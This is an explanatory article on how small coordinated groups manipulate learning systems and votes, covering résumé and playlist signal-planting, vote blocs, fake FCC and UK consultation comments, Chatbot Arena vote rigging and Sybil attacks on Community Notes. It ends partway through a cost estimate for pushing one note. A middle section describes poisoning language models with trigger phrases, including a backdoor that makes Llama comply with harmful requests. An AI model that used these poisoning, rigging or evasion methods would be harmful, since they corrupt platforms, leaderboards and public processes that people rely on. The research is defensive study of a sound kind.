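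An optimal classifier always chooses the most probable label given its training data. Against such a classifier, the group's success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

To reach a target success rate S*, it is therefore enough for the group to have a share of

α = Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ).

Suppose the gap is as large as possible (Δ = 1) and the group wants 90% success. About 0.1% of users are enough if one ordinary input in 10,000 carries the signal, and about 9% are enough if one in 100 does.

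A classifier labels an input that contains a signal based on the training examples that contain the same signal, so a small group can steer the result if the signal is rare in other users' data. On a platform with a million users, a signal with a frequency of one in 10,000 appears in about 100 ordinary inputs. A group of 0.1% of users adds about 1,000 more, so ten out of every 11 examples with the signal come from the group. Users whose data don't contain the signal, more than 99% of the total, have no effect on the result. If the frequency is one in 100, the signal appears in about 9,100 ordinary inputs, and the group needs about 91,000 members to outnumber them by the same ten to one.

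A bare majority would be enough if every input with the signal looked the same. But a signal usually appears in many different inputs, and the ordinary examples might be concentrated where the group has few of its own. Outnumbering the ordinary examples by ten to one guarantees that the group loses in at most a tenth of cases. The formula gives a size that is sufficient even in this worst case, so a smaller group may also succeed.

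The group can change an optimal classifier's predictions only for inputs that carry the signal. The altered data don't change the balance of labels among other inputs, so predictions for those stay the same. The effect on other people depends on who uses the signal. A secret symbol in members' résumés affects only the searches in which those résumés appear, but a group that uses the name of an obscure product as its signal can influence the model's answers to anyone who asks about that product.

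More ambitious goals require larger groups. Members might want the classifier to ignore some feature, such as the length of a video, when it predicts quality. To achieve this, they leave their inputs alone and give each one the label that would be most likely if nobody knew the feature. The sufficient share is then

α = 2τ / (1 − S* + 2τ),

where τ is the average amount by which the feature shifts the probability of a label. If it shifts probabilities by five percentage points, the guarantee for 90% success requires half of all users.

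A group might also want to replace the firm's entire model with one it chooses. Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors, so ordinary data pull the model away from any target that fits them badly. In the simplest case, where training has a single best solution, the group needs at most a share a/(a + b) of users, where a is the strength of that pull at the target model and b is the strength of the opposite pull from the group's data. If the group's data pull nine times as hard, 10% of users are enough. The group therefore needs a smaller share of users to reach a target that fits the ordinary data almost as well as the firm's own model than to reach one that is bad for most users.

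### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a gig platform for freelancers. In more than 2,000 training runs, a small language model learned to tag résumés with up to ten IT skills and occupations. The researchers used 25,000 résumés for training and kept the rest for testing. As a signal, they inserted a dash that appeared nowhere else in the résumés after every 20 words. They then added this dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model gave them the target tag.

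When the group could change both the text and the tags of its résumés, it succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 résumés, or less than 0.4% of the training data. The spacing of the dashes made little difference.

But freelancers may not be able to change their tags if the platform or its clients assign them, so the researchers tested a version in which only people who already had the target tag added the dash. This worked once about 10% of them took part, which was 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. The paper describes this as a few hundred résumés, which is right for database administrators (about 250) and web developers (about 500), but the figure for software developers is about 1,250. Even then, the model included the target tag among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

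The theory offers an explanation for the weaker result. If members can't change labels, their success depends on p, the lowest probability that any ordinary input has the target label. Against an optimal classifier, the sufficient share is

α = (1 − p)ξ / ((1 − S*)p).

For a signal with a frequency of one in 10,000 and a 90% target, this is 0.1% when p is 0.5 and 0.9% when p is 0.1. Many résumés leave little doubt about a person's occupation, which makes p very small. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced some of the tags in the training data with random ones, so that every résumé had some chance of carrying the target tag. The group then became much better at controlling the top prediction. A firm's algorithm is therefore easier to steer when its training data is carelessly labelled.

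These results come from a simulation in which the researchers altered a random sample of résumés and the platform did nothing to resist. A platform that deleted unfamiliar symbols before training would have removed this signal. A common but distinctive phrase would be harder to remove. However, it would have a higher ξ, so the group would need to be larger.

### The best place for a song

In the playlist experiment by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, the results depended heavily on where the fans put their agreed song. The Deezer model learns which songs tend to follow which others, and the researchers trained it on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. The fans choose only where to insert the new song and keep their other songs in the same order, although the paper's subtitle refers to "reordering playlists".

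The researchers measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of playlists that the group altered. A value of 1 means that the group got exactly its proportional share. When the group altered 0.02% of playlists, or about 200, inserting the song at a fixed or random position had no effect. But when each member put the song directly after the least popular track in their playlist, amplification was about 23.

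The signal here is also rare. Nearly half the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so the model has almost no other evidence about what should follow them. A single fan's choice can put the new song among the top recommendations for listeners with similar playlists.

Groups with as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25. In the best case, the method got a song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. For a group with 0.025% of playlists, an amplification of 25 means that the model recommended the song for only about 0.6% of playlists. That could help an unknown artist considerably, but it is far from control of the service.

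Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular tracks, where it could compete in contexts that many listeners share. With 2% of playlists, amplification was about 10, so the song reached roughly 20% of playlists. Random placement also began to work for larger groups, but less well.

To find the rarest track in a playlist, members need to know how popular each song is across the platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used the stream counts that Spotify displayed publicly in 2024. Although these counts were years newer than the playlists, a 1% group still got more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a 0.1% group got about half. Hiding the training data therefore only partly protects a platform if public statistics reveal much the same information.

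### Mistakes, rivals and free riders

The basic theory assumes that all members follow their instructions perfectly. *Sync or Sink* repeated the résumé experiment with some members who used the wrong symbol, put it in the wrong places or chose the wrong tag. When these members got both the symbol and the tag wrong, the success rate of a 0.5% group fell from nearly 100% to just under 60% at high levels of error. The drop was much smaller when they got only the symbol wrong. Putting the right symbol in the wrong places also did less harm than using the wrong symbol.

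A group of 0.25% of users in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group had more members following the instructions correctly (0.3% of all users, compared with 0.225%), so the members who made mistakes must have done active harm. The model probably treated their symbols as similar to the agreed one, so their wrong tags counted as evidence against the group's aim. The researchers' formula includes a penalty for this that grows with the number of mistaken members relative to correct ones, the overlap between their signals and the strength of the conflicting label.

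The same penalty applies if the conflicting data come from infiltrators or a rival group. In earlier experiments with two groups, both did much worse if they used the same signal to promote different labels, and they sometimes interfered with each other even when their signals differed. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups and varies how many features each one plants. When one group planted 17 features and its rival planted fewer, the first group benefited from the features that the rival left uncontested. When several groups are active on a platform, each may therefore find it harder to steer than the single-group results suggest, but the platform's predictions could still get worse.

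A group also has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues consider members who each pay a cost c, while outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit without paying anything. Joining makes sense for a self-interested person only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success rate exceeds 40%. The group can then grow by itself, but until that point somebody has to organise or subsidise it. A signal that anyone can copy makes recruitment harder, because freelancers who learn about the dash could wait until training is over and then add it to their résumés. A Sybil attacker, who runs many accounts, doesn't need to recruit anyone and so has an advantage over a real movement of the same size.

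### How the firm trains its model

The size a group needs also depends on how the firm trains its model. With both the résumé model and the music recommender, the group did worse when training stopped earlier. This matches the theory, which predicts that when the gap is 1 and a classifier's estimates of label probabilities can be off by up to ε, the sufficient group size for a rare signal rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε). An error of 25 percentage points would double it. But training worse models is a poor defense, because the firm's ordinary users would also get worse predictions.

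Firms that want a model to work well for every subgroup of users, often for reasons of fairness, may use training methods that give more weight to data on which the model performs badly. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that these methods help small coordinated groups and hinder large ones, compared with ordinary training. Their analysis replaces a group's share of the data with its effective size, which is its share of the total weight. If a group makes up 1% of the data and each of its examples counts five times as much as anyone else's, its effective size is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 4.8%.

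This is probably because the model at first gets a small group's strange examples wrong, so the method gives them extra weight, as it would for a neglected minority. The model learns a large group's signal early, so the extra weight goes to other people's data. This is a dilemma for the firm, which may not be able to tell from the training data alone whether an unusual cluster of examples comes from an underserved community or from a campaign.

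Some of these methods also use a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Ben-Dov and colleagues found that the result then depended strongly on the group's share of this validation set. A firm can reduce that risk by collecting validation data from sources the group can't easily reach.

Standard training methods tend to find simple patterns first and may overlook more complicated ones, even if those are informative. A group can exploit this by building its signal around features that the model overlooks. The signal then faces less competition from ordinary data than the theory assumes, so the group can do better than it would against an optimal classifier. Whether a worse model is safer therefore depends on what kind of mistakes it makes.

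Training with differential privacy makes a model harder for a small group to steer. The method limits what a model can reveal about any one person by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The cap also limits how far the group's examples can shift the model, and the noise obscures the pattern they are meant to teach. In *Crowding Out The Noise*, stronger privacy meant that a group had to be larger to achieve near-perfect success on résumés, two sets of images and bank marketing data. However, the cap and noise also make the model less accurate for everyone. The paper concludes that a firm can't rely on privacy to prevent significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive.

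### Share or absolute number

The number of members a group needs to plant a signal depends on how many ordinary inputs already carry that signal. For a 90% target and the largest gap, the formula amounts to ten altered inputs for every ordinary input that carries it. If a platform doubles in size, the group needs no extra members if the new users never use the signal, but it has to double too if they use it as often as the old ones did. Researchers usually describe a group by its share of users, which suggests that a platform becomes safer as it grows, but this is true only if the new users also use the signal.

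*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) simulates a platform with a million users that rates cars as excellent, good, average or poor. A group opposed to SUVs wanted the model to rate certain SUVs as poor, although other users' data mostly rated them as excellent. The paper's formula estimated that the group would need about 10% of users, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. About 3% was enough to stop the model from rating those SUVs as excellent, whatever rating it gave instead. That is still 30,000 people, far more than the 100 résumés that were enough when the signal was a unique symbol.

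Absolute size also mattered in this simulation, because members can pool their data to estimate what everybody else is doing. The error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so a group 100 times as large can be ten times as precise. A group with the same share of users could therefore guarantee itself more success on a larger platform, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. However, they compared platforms of different sizes only by the success a group can guarantee in advance, not by its actual success. They also assume that members resemble the general population. People who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, which would make their estimates less reliable.

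The best evidence that absolute numbers matter comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in it. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden response (here, gibberish) that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

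The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave them no noticeable protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

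Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack's success. The researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

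Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model with enough capacity to memorise unusual data. The experiments on poisoning through user ratings gave a similar result.

These findings are compatible with the theory of rare signals. If a trigger never appears in ordinary text, ξ is zero and the group has no contradicting examples to outnumber. An ideal learner would then need only a handful of examples, but a real model has to encounter a pattern repeatedly before it learns it. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned text. A group therefore has to provide enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, and enough to outweigh any ordinary examples that contradict it. Only the first requirement matters for a unique trigger, so the number of examples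 needed stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. The second requirement dominates when the target is a widely discussed subject or a popular product, and the group's share then matters again.

When a fixed number of documents is enough, an attack may not require a group, since one person can write 250 web pages. The hard part is getting those pages into the training data. Larger datasets may make this easier, because developers collect text from more places while the number of documents the attacker needs stays the same.

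These experiments do not establish that 250 documents can corrupt a commercial chatbot. They covered only a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might require more examples. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the extensive later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

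## Swinging votes, ratings and leaderboards

A coordinated group has an advantage in a vote because its votes all add up, while independent votes largely cancel out. But it can't get around its opponents by choosing a signal nobody else uses, because every ballot for the other side counts against it.

### Why a bloc outweighs its numbers

Suppose 10,000 people each choose between options A and B by tossing a coin. On average neither option leads. The standard deviation of the lead, or how far it typically strays from zero, is the square root of the number of voters, which is 100 votes here. A typical result is therefore about 5,050 to 4,950, so nearly all the votes cancel out.

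If a bloc of 200 people now joins and they all vote for A, A loses only if B is more than 200 votes ahead among everyone else. A lead that large is more than two standard deviations and happens about 2% of the time, so the bloc wins about 98% of the time with less than 2% of the votes. If the 200 newcomers had tossed coins too, they would typically have shifted the lead by only about 14 votes.

The bloc is much weaker when the honest voters have a preference. If they split 52 to 48 in favour of B, B's expected lead is 400 votes. The bloc cuts this to 200 and wins only if chance supplies the rest, which again happens about 2% of the time. To win 98% of the time, it would need 600 members. In general, if n honest voters favour the other side by a margin d (here 0.04), a bloc needs about

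dn + 2√n

members for a 98% chance of winning.

| Honest voters | Bloc needed if they are evenly split | Bloc needed if they split 52 to 48 against it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 42,000 |

In an evenly split electorate, the share of votes a bloc needs to swing the result shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, but against a 52 to 48 majority it never falls below about 4%.

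The square root also appears in elections with more candidates. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) describes an earlier proof by Procaccia and Rosenschein about rules that award points for each position in a voter's ranking. In a very large electorate, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, and one much larger than √n can almost always elect any candidate it likes. Xia and Conitzer extended this to a family of rules that includes nearly all the common ones. Mossel and his co-authors then found that the power of a coalition of c√n members rises smoothly with c, so an operator can't name a size below which blocs are harmless. The coin-tossing example shows the same pattern: a bloc of 50 wins 69% of the time, a bloc of 100 84%, and a bloc of 200 98%.

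These results hold for a fixed number of candidates and a rule that treats all voters alike. They also require that no candidate's chance of winning shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows. This excludes the 52 to 48 contest, since with a million voters the weaker side would almost never win unaided. The square-root result therefore applies to close contests, and a bloc facing a settled majority has to grow in proportion to the electorate.

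The proofs also assume that voters decide independently, which Mossel and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. Real voters follow the same news. Suppose news shifts every voter's probability of choosing A by the same amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Among 10,000 voters, the standard deviation of the lead then rises from 100 to about 412 votes, and the bloc of 200 wins only 69% of the time. Such shared shifts can outweigh a small bloc, but they may also help it.

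Under many voting rules, working out how a coalition should vote is computationally very hard in the worst case. Some researchers had hoped this difficulty would protect elections, but Mossel and colleagues argue that the smooth rise in a coalition's power suggests typical cases are easy.

### How early votes attract more

Many websites show people the current score before they vote, so a few early votes may influence everyone who comes later. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment covering more than 100,000 comments on a social news site where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments one extra upvote or downvote and left the others alone, so differences in quality can't explain the results.

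The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other users offset them with upvotes, so final scores didn't fall significantly. It was therefore easier to promote a comment on this site than to bury one. The effect appeared in discussions of some subjects, such as politics and business, but not others, such as economics.

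A bloc can therefore partly make up for its small size by voting early. The experiment tested only one extra vote per comment, so it doesn't show how much a hundred would add. The effect could be larger on sites that sort comments by score, because early votes also bring a comment more readers. Some forums hide scores for the first few hours to prevent this, but early readers then can't see what others found useful.

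### Fake profiles and recommendations

An average rating is easiest to move when few people have rated the item. If a restaurant has 20 ratings with an average of 3.5 stars, ten fake five-star ratings raise it to 4.0. If it has 2,000 ratings, the same ten raise the average by less than 0.01. A median usually gives an extreme rating less influence because it depends only on the middle rating.

Recommenders are more complicated because they use each person's ratings to predict what other people will like. Lam and Riedl tested how adding fake profiles affects a film recommender in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), one of the papers that began the study of rating manipulation. "Shilling" originally meant posing as a satisfied customer to attract real ones.

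The recommender predicted what a person would enjoy from the ratings of users with similar tastes. A fake profile that gave top marks to one film and rated nothing else would resemble nobody, so it would have little influence. Lam and Riedl's profiles therefore also rated many other films, with scores close to the average. These profiles worked better when they matched each film's own average, which many sites publish, than when they used a single average for all films. In the playlist experiment, public stream counts similarly helped fans choose where to put their song.

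Films with few ratings were easier to promote. A recommender that compared films with one another resisted the attack better than one that compared users. The usual measure of performance barely changed during an attack, as in the later experiments on poisoning a chatbot through ratings.

### Polls and public consultations

In 2009 Time magazine asked its readers to rate candidates for its annual list of the world's 100 most influential people. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan put the forum's founder, Christopher Poole, in first place with nearly 16.8 million recorded votes. They also arranged the names below his so that the first letters of the top 21 spelled an in-joke. Paul Lamere, a software developer who documented the campaign on the blog Music Machinery, reported that the group relied on automated voting until Time added a puzzle to block programs. Members then solved the puzzles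 by hand and kept their message in place. Time published the result anyway, but little was at stake because its editors chose the actual list themselves.

Government consultations have more serious consequences, although officials don't have to follow the majority. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that prevented internet providers from blocking or slowing content or charging for priority. The New York Attorney General's office later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

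The fake comments supported both sides. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says that the industry paid more than $4 million, or about 50 cents per comment, to "lead generators", firms that collect people's details for marketing. Some of these firms offered prizes to attract people. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) describes how the companies involved impersonated millions of Americans. The investigation found no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud.

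Another 9.3 million fake comments favoured keeping the rules. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them. One unpaid person thus produced nearly as many comments as an industry's multimillion-dollar campaign. The two sides' fake comments would almost have cancelled out in a simple count. The FCC went ahead with the repeal, but its chairman had supported it from the start, so there is little reason to think the fake comments decided the matter. They did make it much harder to find out what the remaining four million comments said.

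The UK government consulted the public on smoking and vaping from October to December 2023. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials attributed 90,835 to automated programs. These responses didn't follow the path a person would take through the form, and many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

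A 2026 study of the episode by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, published in the journal *Tobacco Control*, found that the automated responses would have reversed the result on one question, about restricting disposable vapes. Without those responses, 79.6% of respondents supported restrictions, but with every response included, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of the study.

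The attempt was crude. All but two of the automated responses answered only three questions, and none included written comments, although the form had 27 boxes for them. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology, and a simple program could have given the same answers. Language models now make it easy to add varied written answers, so a similar campaign today might be much harder to spot.

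Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the government's classification because officials refused their requests for the full data. Officials released only the content of the flagged responses, without the technical records used to identify them. The evidence is still fairly strong, because tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have answered the same three questions in almost exactly the same way. Maani and Gilmore describe the pattern as consistent with a coordinated campaign, but nobody has established who sent the responses, and they say the available data can't identify the source or any commercial sponsor.

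The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also presents this as the first known case of large-scale bot interference in an official public health consultation. That is doubtful, because the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* described an earlier case in which one program sent at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments to the US Food and Drug Administration in four days. The university's narrower claim, that the study is the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference, may still be right.

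Organised campaigns can also dominate a consultation without using bots. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. A study reported by SEATCA, a Southeast Asian alliance for tobacco control, found that more than a quarter of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian government consultation contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. Many of the people who send such responses may sincerely hold the views in them, so it would be unfair to delete the responses, though it would be a mistake to treat them as a representative sample of the public.

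A consultation that collects arguments and evidence is harder for a group to swing than one that reports the percentage of responses on each side, because 90,000 copies of an argument are no more persuasive than one. Officials can measure public opinion separately by surveying a random sample, since a group's members can't volunteer to be in it. They can also try to block bots, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

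### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the user picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site calculates scores from all the votes, using the same kind of formula used in preference training, so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. A high position is valuable publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat.

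*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that models have recognisable habits of wording, so a voter can favour one even when the models' names are hidden. For most models, a simple program that counted words in the answers to well-chosen prompts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from the target model. A developer could recognise its own model even more easily by keeping a record of everything the model writes.

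The researchers simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes. The models in second to fifth place each needed between 322 and 1,236 rigged votes to move up one position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 3,127 to climb from fifth to first. The lowest-ranked model they tested, which had received far fewer honest votes, needed only 381 to climb four places.

The 3,127 votes amount to less than 0.2% of all votes on the site, but about 6.6% of those involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall number of voters is therefore a poor measure of how well a leaderboard protects any one model. However, each model appeared in only about 1.5% of match-ups, so the attacker had to submit roughly 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to vote for the target model. An operator can count and limit those prompts.

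*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of this waiting. Since the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can change the target's position. For example, votes against a rival just ahead of the target help the target overtake it. In an idealised test, 20,000 rigged votes lifted the target by about ten places with this method, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's own match-ups. The target gained at least five places with this method even when it never appeared in a match-up.

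Adding as many as 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place on average. These votes mostly reproduced the existing scores, so they diluted the rigged votes without reversing their effect. However, the target in these tests ranked far from the top, and the attacker had unusually good information. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, an attacker who could see only the public scores gained about three places on average.

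Both teams tested defences. Huang and colleagues began with the cost of an attack. If an attacker needs N actions, each account allows m, an account costs a and an action costs b, the total is

(N/m) × a + N × b + D,

where N/m is rounded up and D is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target model. They put D at $440, which would be almost the whole cost on a site without protection. Requiring people to log in raises a, and limiting each account's activity lowers m. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts would require 2,060 accounts. Login may also discourage honest users or change how they behave once they no longer feel anonymous.

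The site could also reject prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to learn to recognise the target's answers to every new prompt, which Huang and colleagues estimated would cost about $2.20 each. For 206,000 prompts, that would be about $450,000. This estimate is probably too high. Min and colleagues trained a program that could often identify models from their answers to unfamiliar prompts, so an attacker may not have to pay for each prompt separately.

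Another defence looks for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. This detected attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but they could avoid detection by copying the public ranking in those match-ups. Huang and colleagues therefore propose publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that votes copied from it can be detected. Adding more noise makes imitators easier to catch but the leaderboard less useful to everyone else. In the tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker who cast about 20% of their votes as an ordinary user would reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain from the attack.

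Min and colleagues also tried a filter that discarded surprising votes. If past results implied that one model had more than a 70% chance of winning a match-up, the filter ignored any vote for its opponent. The attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter would also remove many honest votes for weaker models and exaggerate the favourites' lead, so its harm seems to outweigh its benefit.

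Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on protections. The site already had bot detection, limits on activity and checks for suspicious voting. In January 2025 the researchers reported that it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. These may stop casual cheating, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) casts doubt on reCAPTCHA, which it says the site was already using. The paper describes an October 2024 trial in which a program submitted 100 prompts to the live site and got past both its bot detection and reCAPTCHA.

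Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker's votes can look much like anyone else's.

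## Fact-checking that requires agreement between opposing camps

On Chatbot Arena, every vote counts the same, so a group can move the ranking by voting often enough. X's fact-checking programme, Community Notes, works differently. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Researchers call this bridging.

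X, then called Twitter, piloted the programme as Birdwatch in 2021. At first, a simple majority of raters could publish a note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that contributors' ratings became less polarised after a bridging algorithm replaced the majority rule. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

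*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which published notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. This effect gives people a reason to keep notes off misleading posts they benefit from and to get bad notes published on accurate posts they want to discredit.

### How a note earns its score

The algorithm codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts the rating r that contributor u will give note n as

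r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the average level of ratings across the programme, and i_u measures how lenient the contributor is. The contributor's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's leaning, f_n, are each positive on one side of the main political divide and negative on the other, so the last term raises the prediction when contributor and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's score, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. To appear on X, a note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass several other checks.

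The algorithm infers which side a contributor is on by searching for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n, so when either could explain a note's support, the algorithm attributes much of it to the note's leaning.

The invented example below has two camps, A and B, with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. μ and every contributor's leniency are 0.17, about average on X. The calculation keeps these numbers fixed and fits only the note's leaning and score.

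| Ratings the note receives | Viewpoint term, f_u · f_n | Score, i_n | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Helpful, all from camp A | +0.33 for A | 0.27 | No |
| 400 Helpful, all from camp A | +0.36 for A | 0.29 | No |
| 20 Helpful from A, 20 Not Helpful from B | +0.42 for A, −0.42 for B | 0.13 | No |
| 20 Helpful from A, 20 Helpful from B | 0 | 0.54 | Yes |

A Helpful rating counts as 1. The programme's average and the contributor's leniency account for 0.34 of it, which leaves 0.66 to explain. When all the support comes from camp A, a leaning towards A explains half of this, and i_n reaches only 0.27. When the support comes from both camps, a leaning towards A would improve the predictions for A's members but worsen them for B's. The leaning therefore stays at zero, and i_n has to account for the support. Having ten times as many supporters from camp A, 400 people, hardly raises i_n,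 although in a simple vote they would outweigh 399 opponents.

Even a note that both camps like needs a certain number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as about nine extra ratings from people who found the note no more helpful than average. If k contributors, evenly split between the camps, all rate a note as Helpful, its score is about

0.66 × k / (k + 9),

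which first reaches 0.40 at 14 ratings. This keeps a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good ones. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core algorithm, 529,847 unpublished notes passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them would eventually have reached it if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had.

### Manufactured disagreement

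The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints entirely from their past ratings, so one person can run several accounts that seem to disagree with one another, then have them all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this Sybil attack would work against the core formula, using a copy of X's data so that live notes weren't affected. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

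In one simulation, the researchers assigned different viewpoints to 100 fake accounts and had each rate 100 existing notes to match. The algorithm then placed the accounts at viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, so both camps contained fake accounts. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, all ratings, which lets attackers estimate where the algorithm will place an account and also made this study possible.

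Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten, assuming the attacker's accounts can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1, as real contributors' accounts do. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range that the fake accounts actually reached.

The attack works best on notes that have nearly qualified. Between 27% and 32% of the notes below the threshold needed fewer than ten extra ratings to be published, compared with 1% or less of the lowest-scoring quarter. No note with a score below −0.05, the level at which X can mark a note as Not Helpful, could be published with so few. A small group could therefore push through a mediocre or disputed note, but would have much more trouble with one that contributors had clearly rejected.

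The analysis also showed that a Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If the contributors' own numbers stay fixed, the algorithm is fitting a straight line to a graph of contributors' ratings, minus μ and their leniency, against their viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's leaning, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n. If everyone who has rated the note so far has a viewpoint near 0.5 and likes it, a Not Helpful rating from someone at 1.0 pulls down the far end of the line. The line pivots around the cluster at 0.5, so its height at zero, i_n, rises.

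For the first note in the table, this hostile rating would raise i_n from 0.27 to 0.32, while a Helpful rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.28. The hostile rating makes the note look less partisan, even though nobody in camp B has rated it. This happens only when the existing raters have very similar viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues say a Not Helpful rating is rarely an attacker's best way to promote a note. X also requires Helpful ratings from both sides, which would stop this note from appearing.

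### The price of one note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of pushing a single note over the threshold as

C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v.

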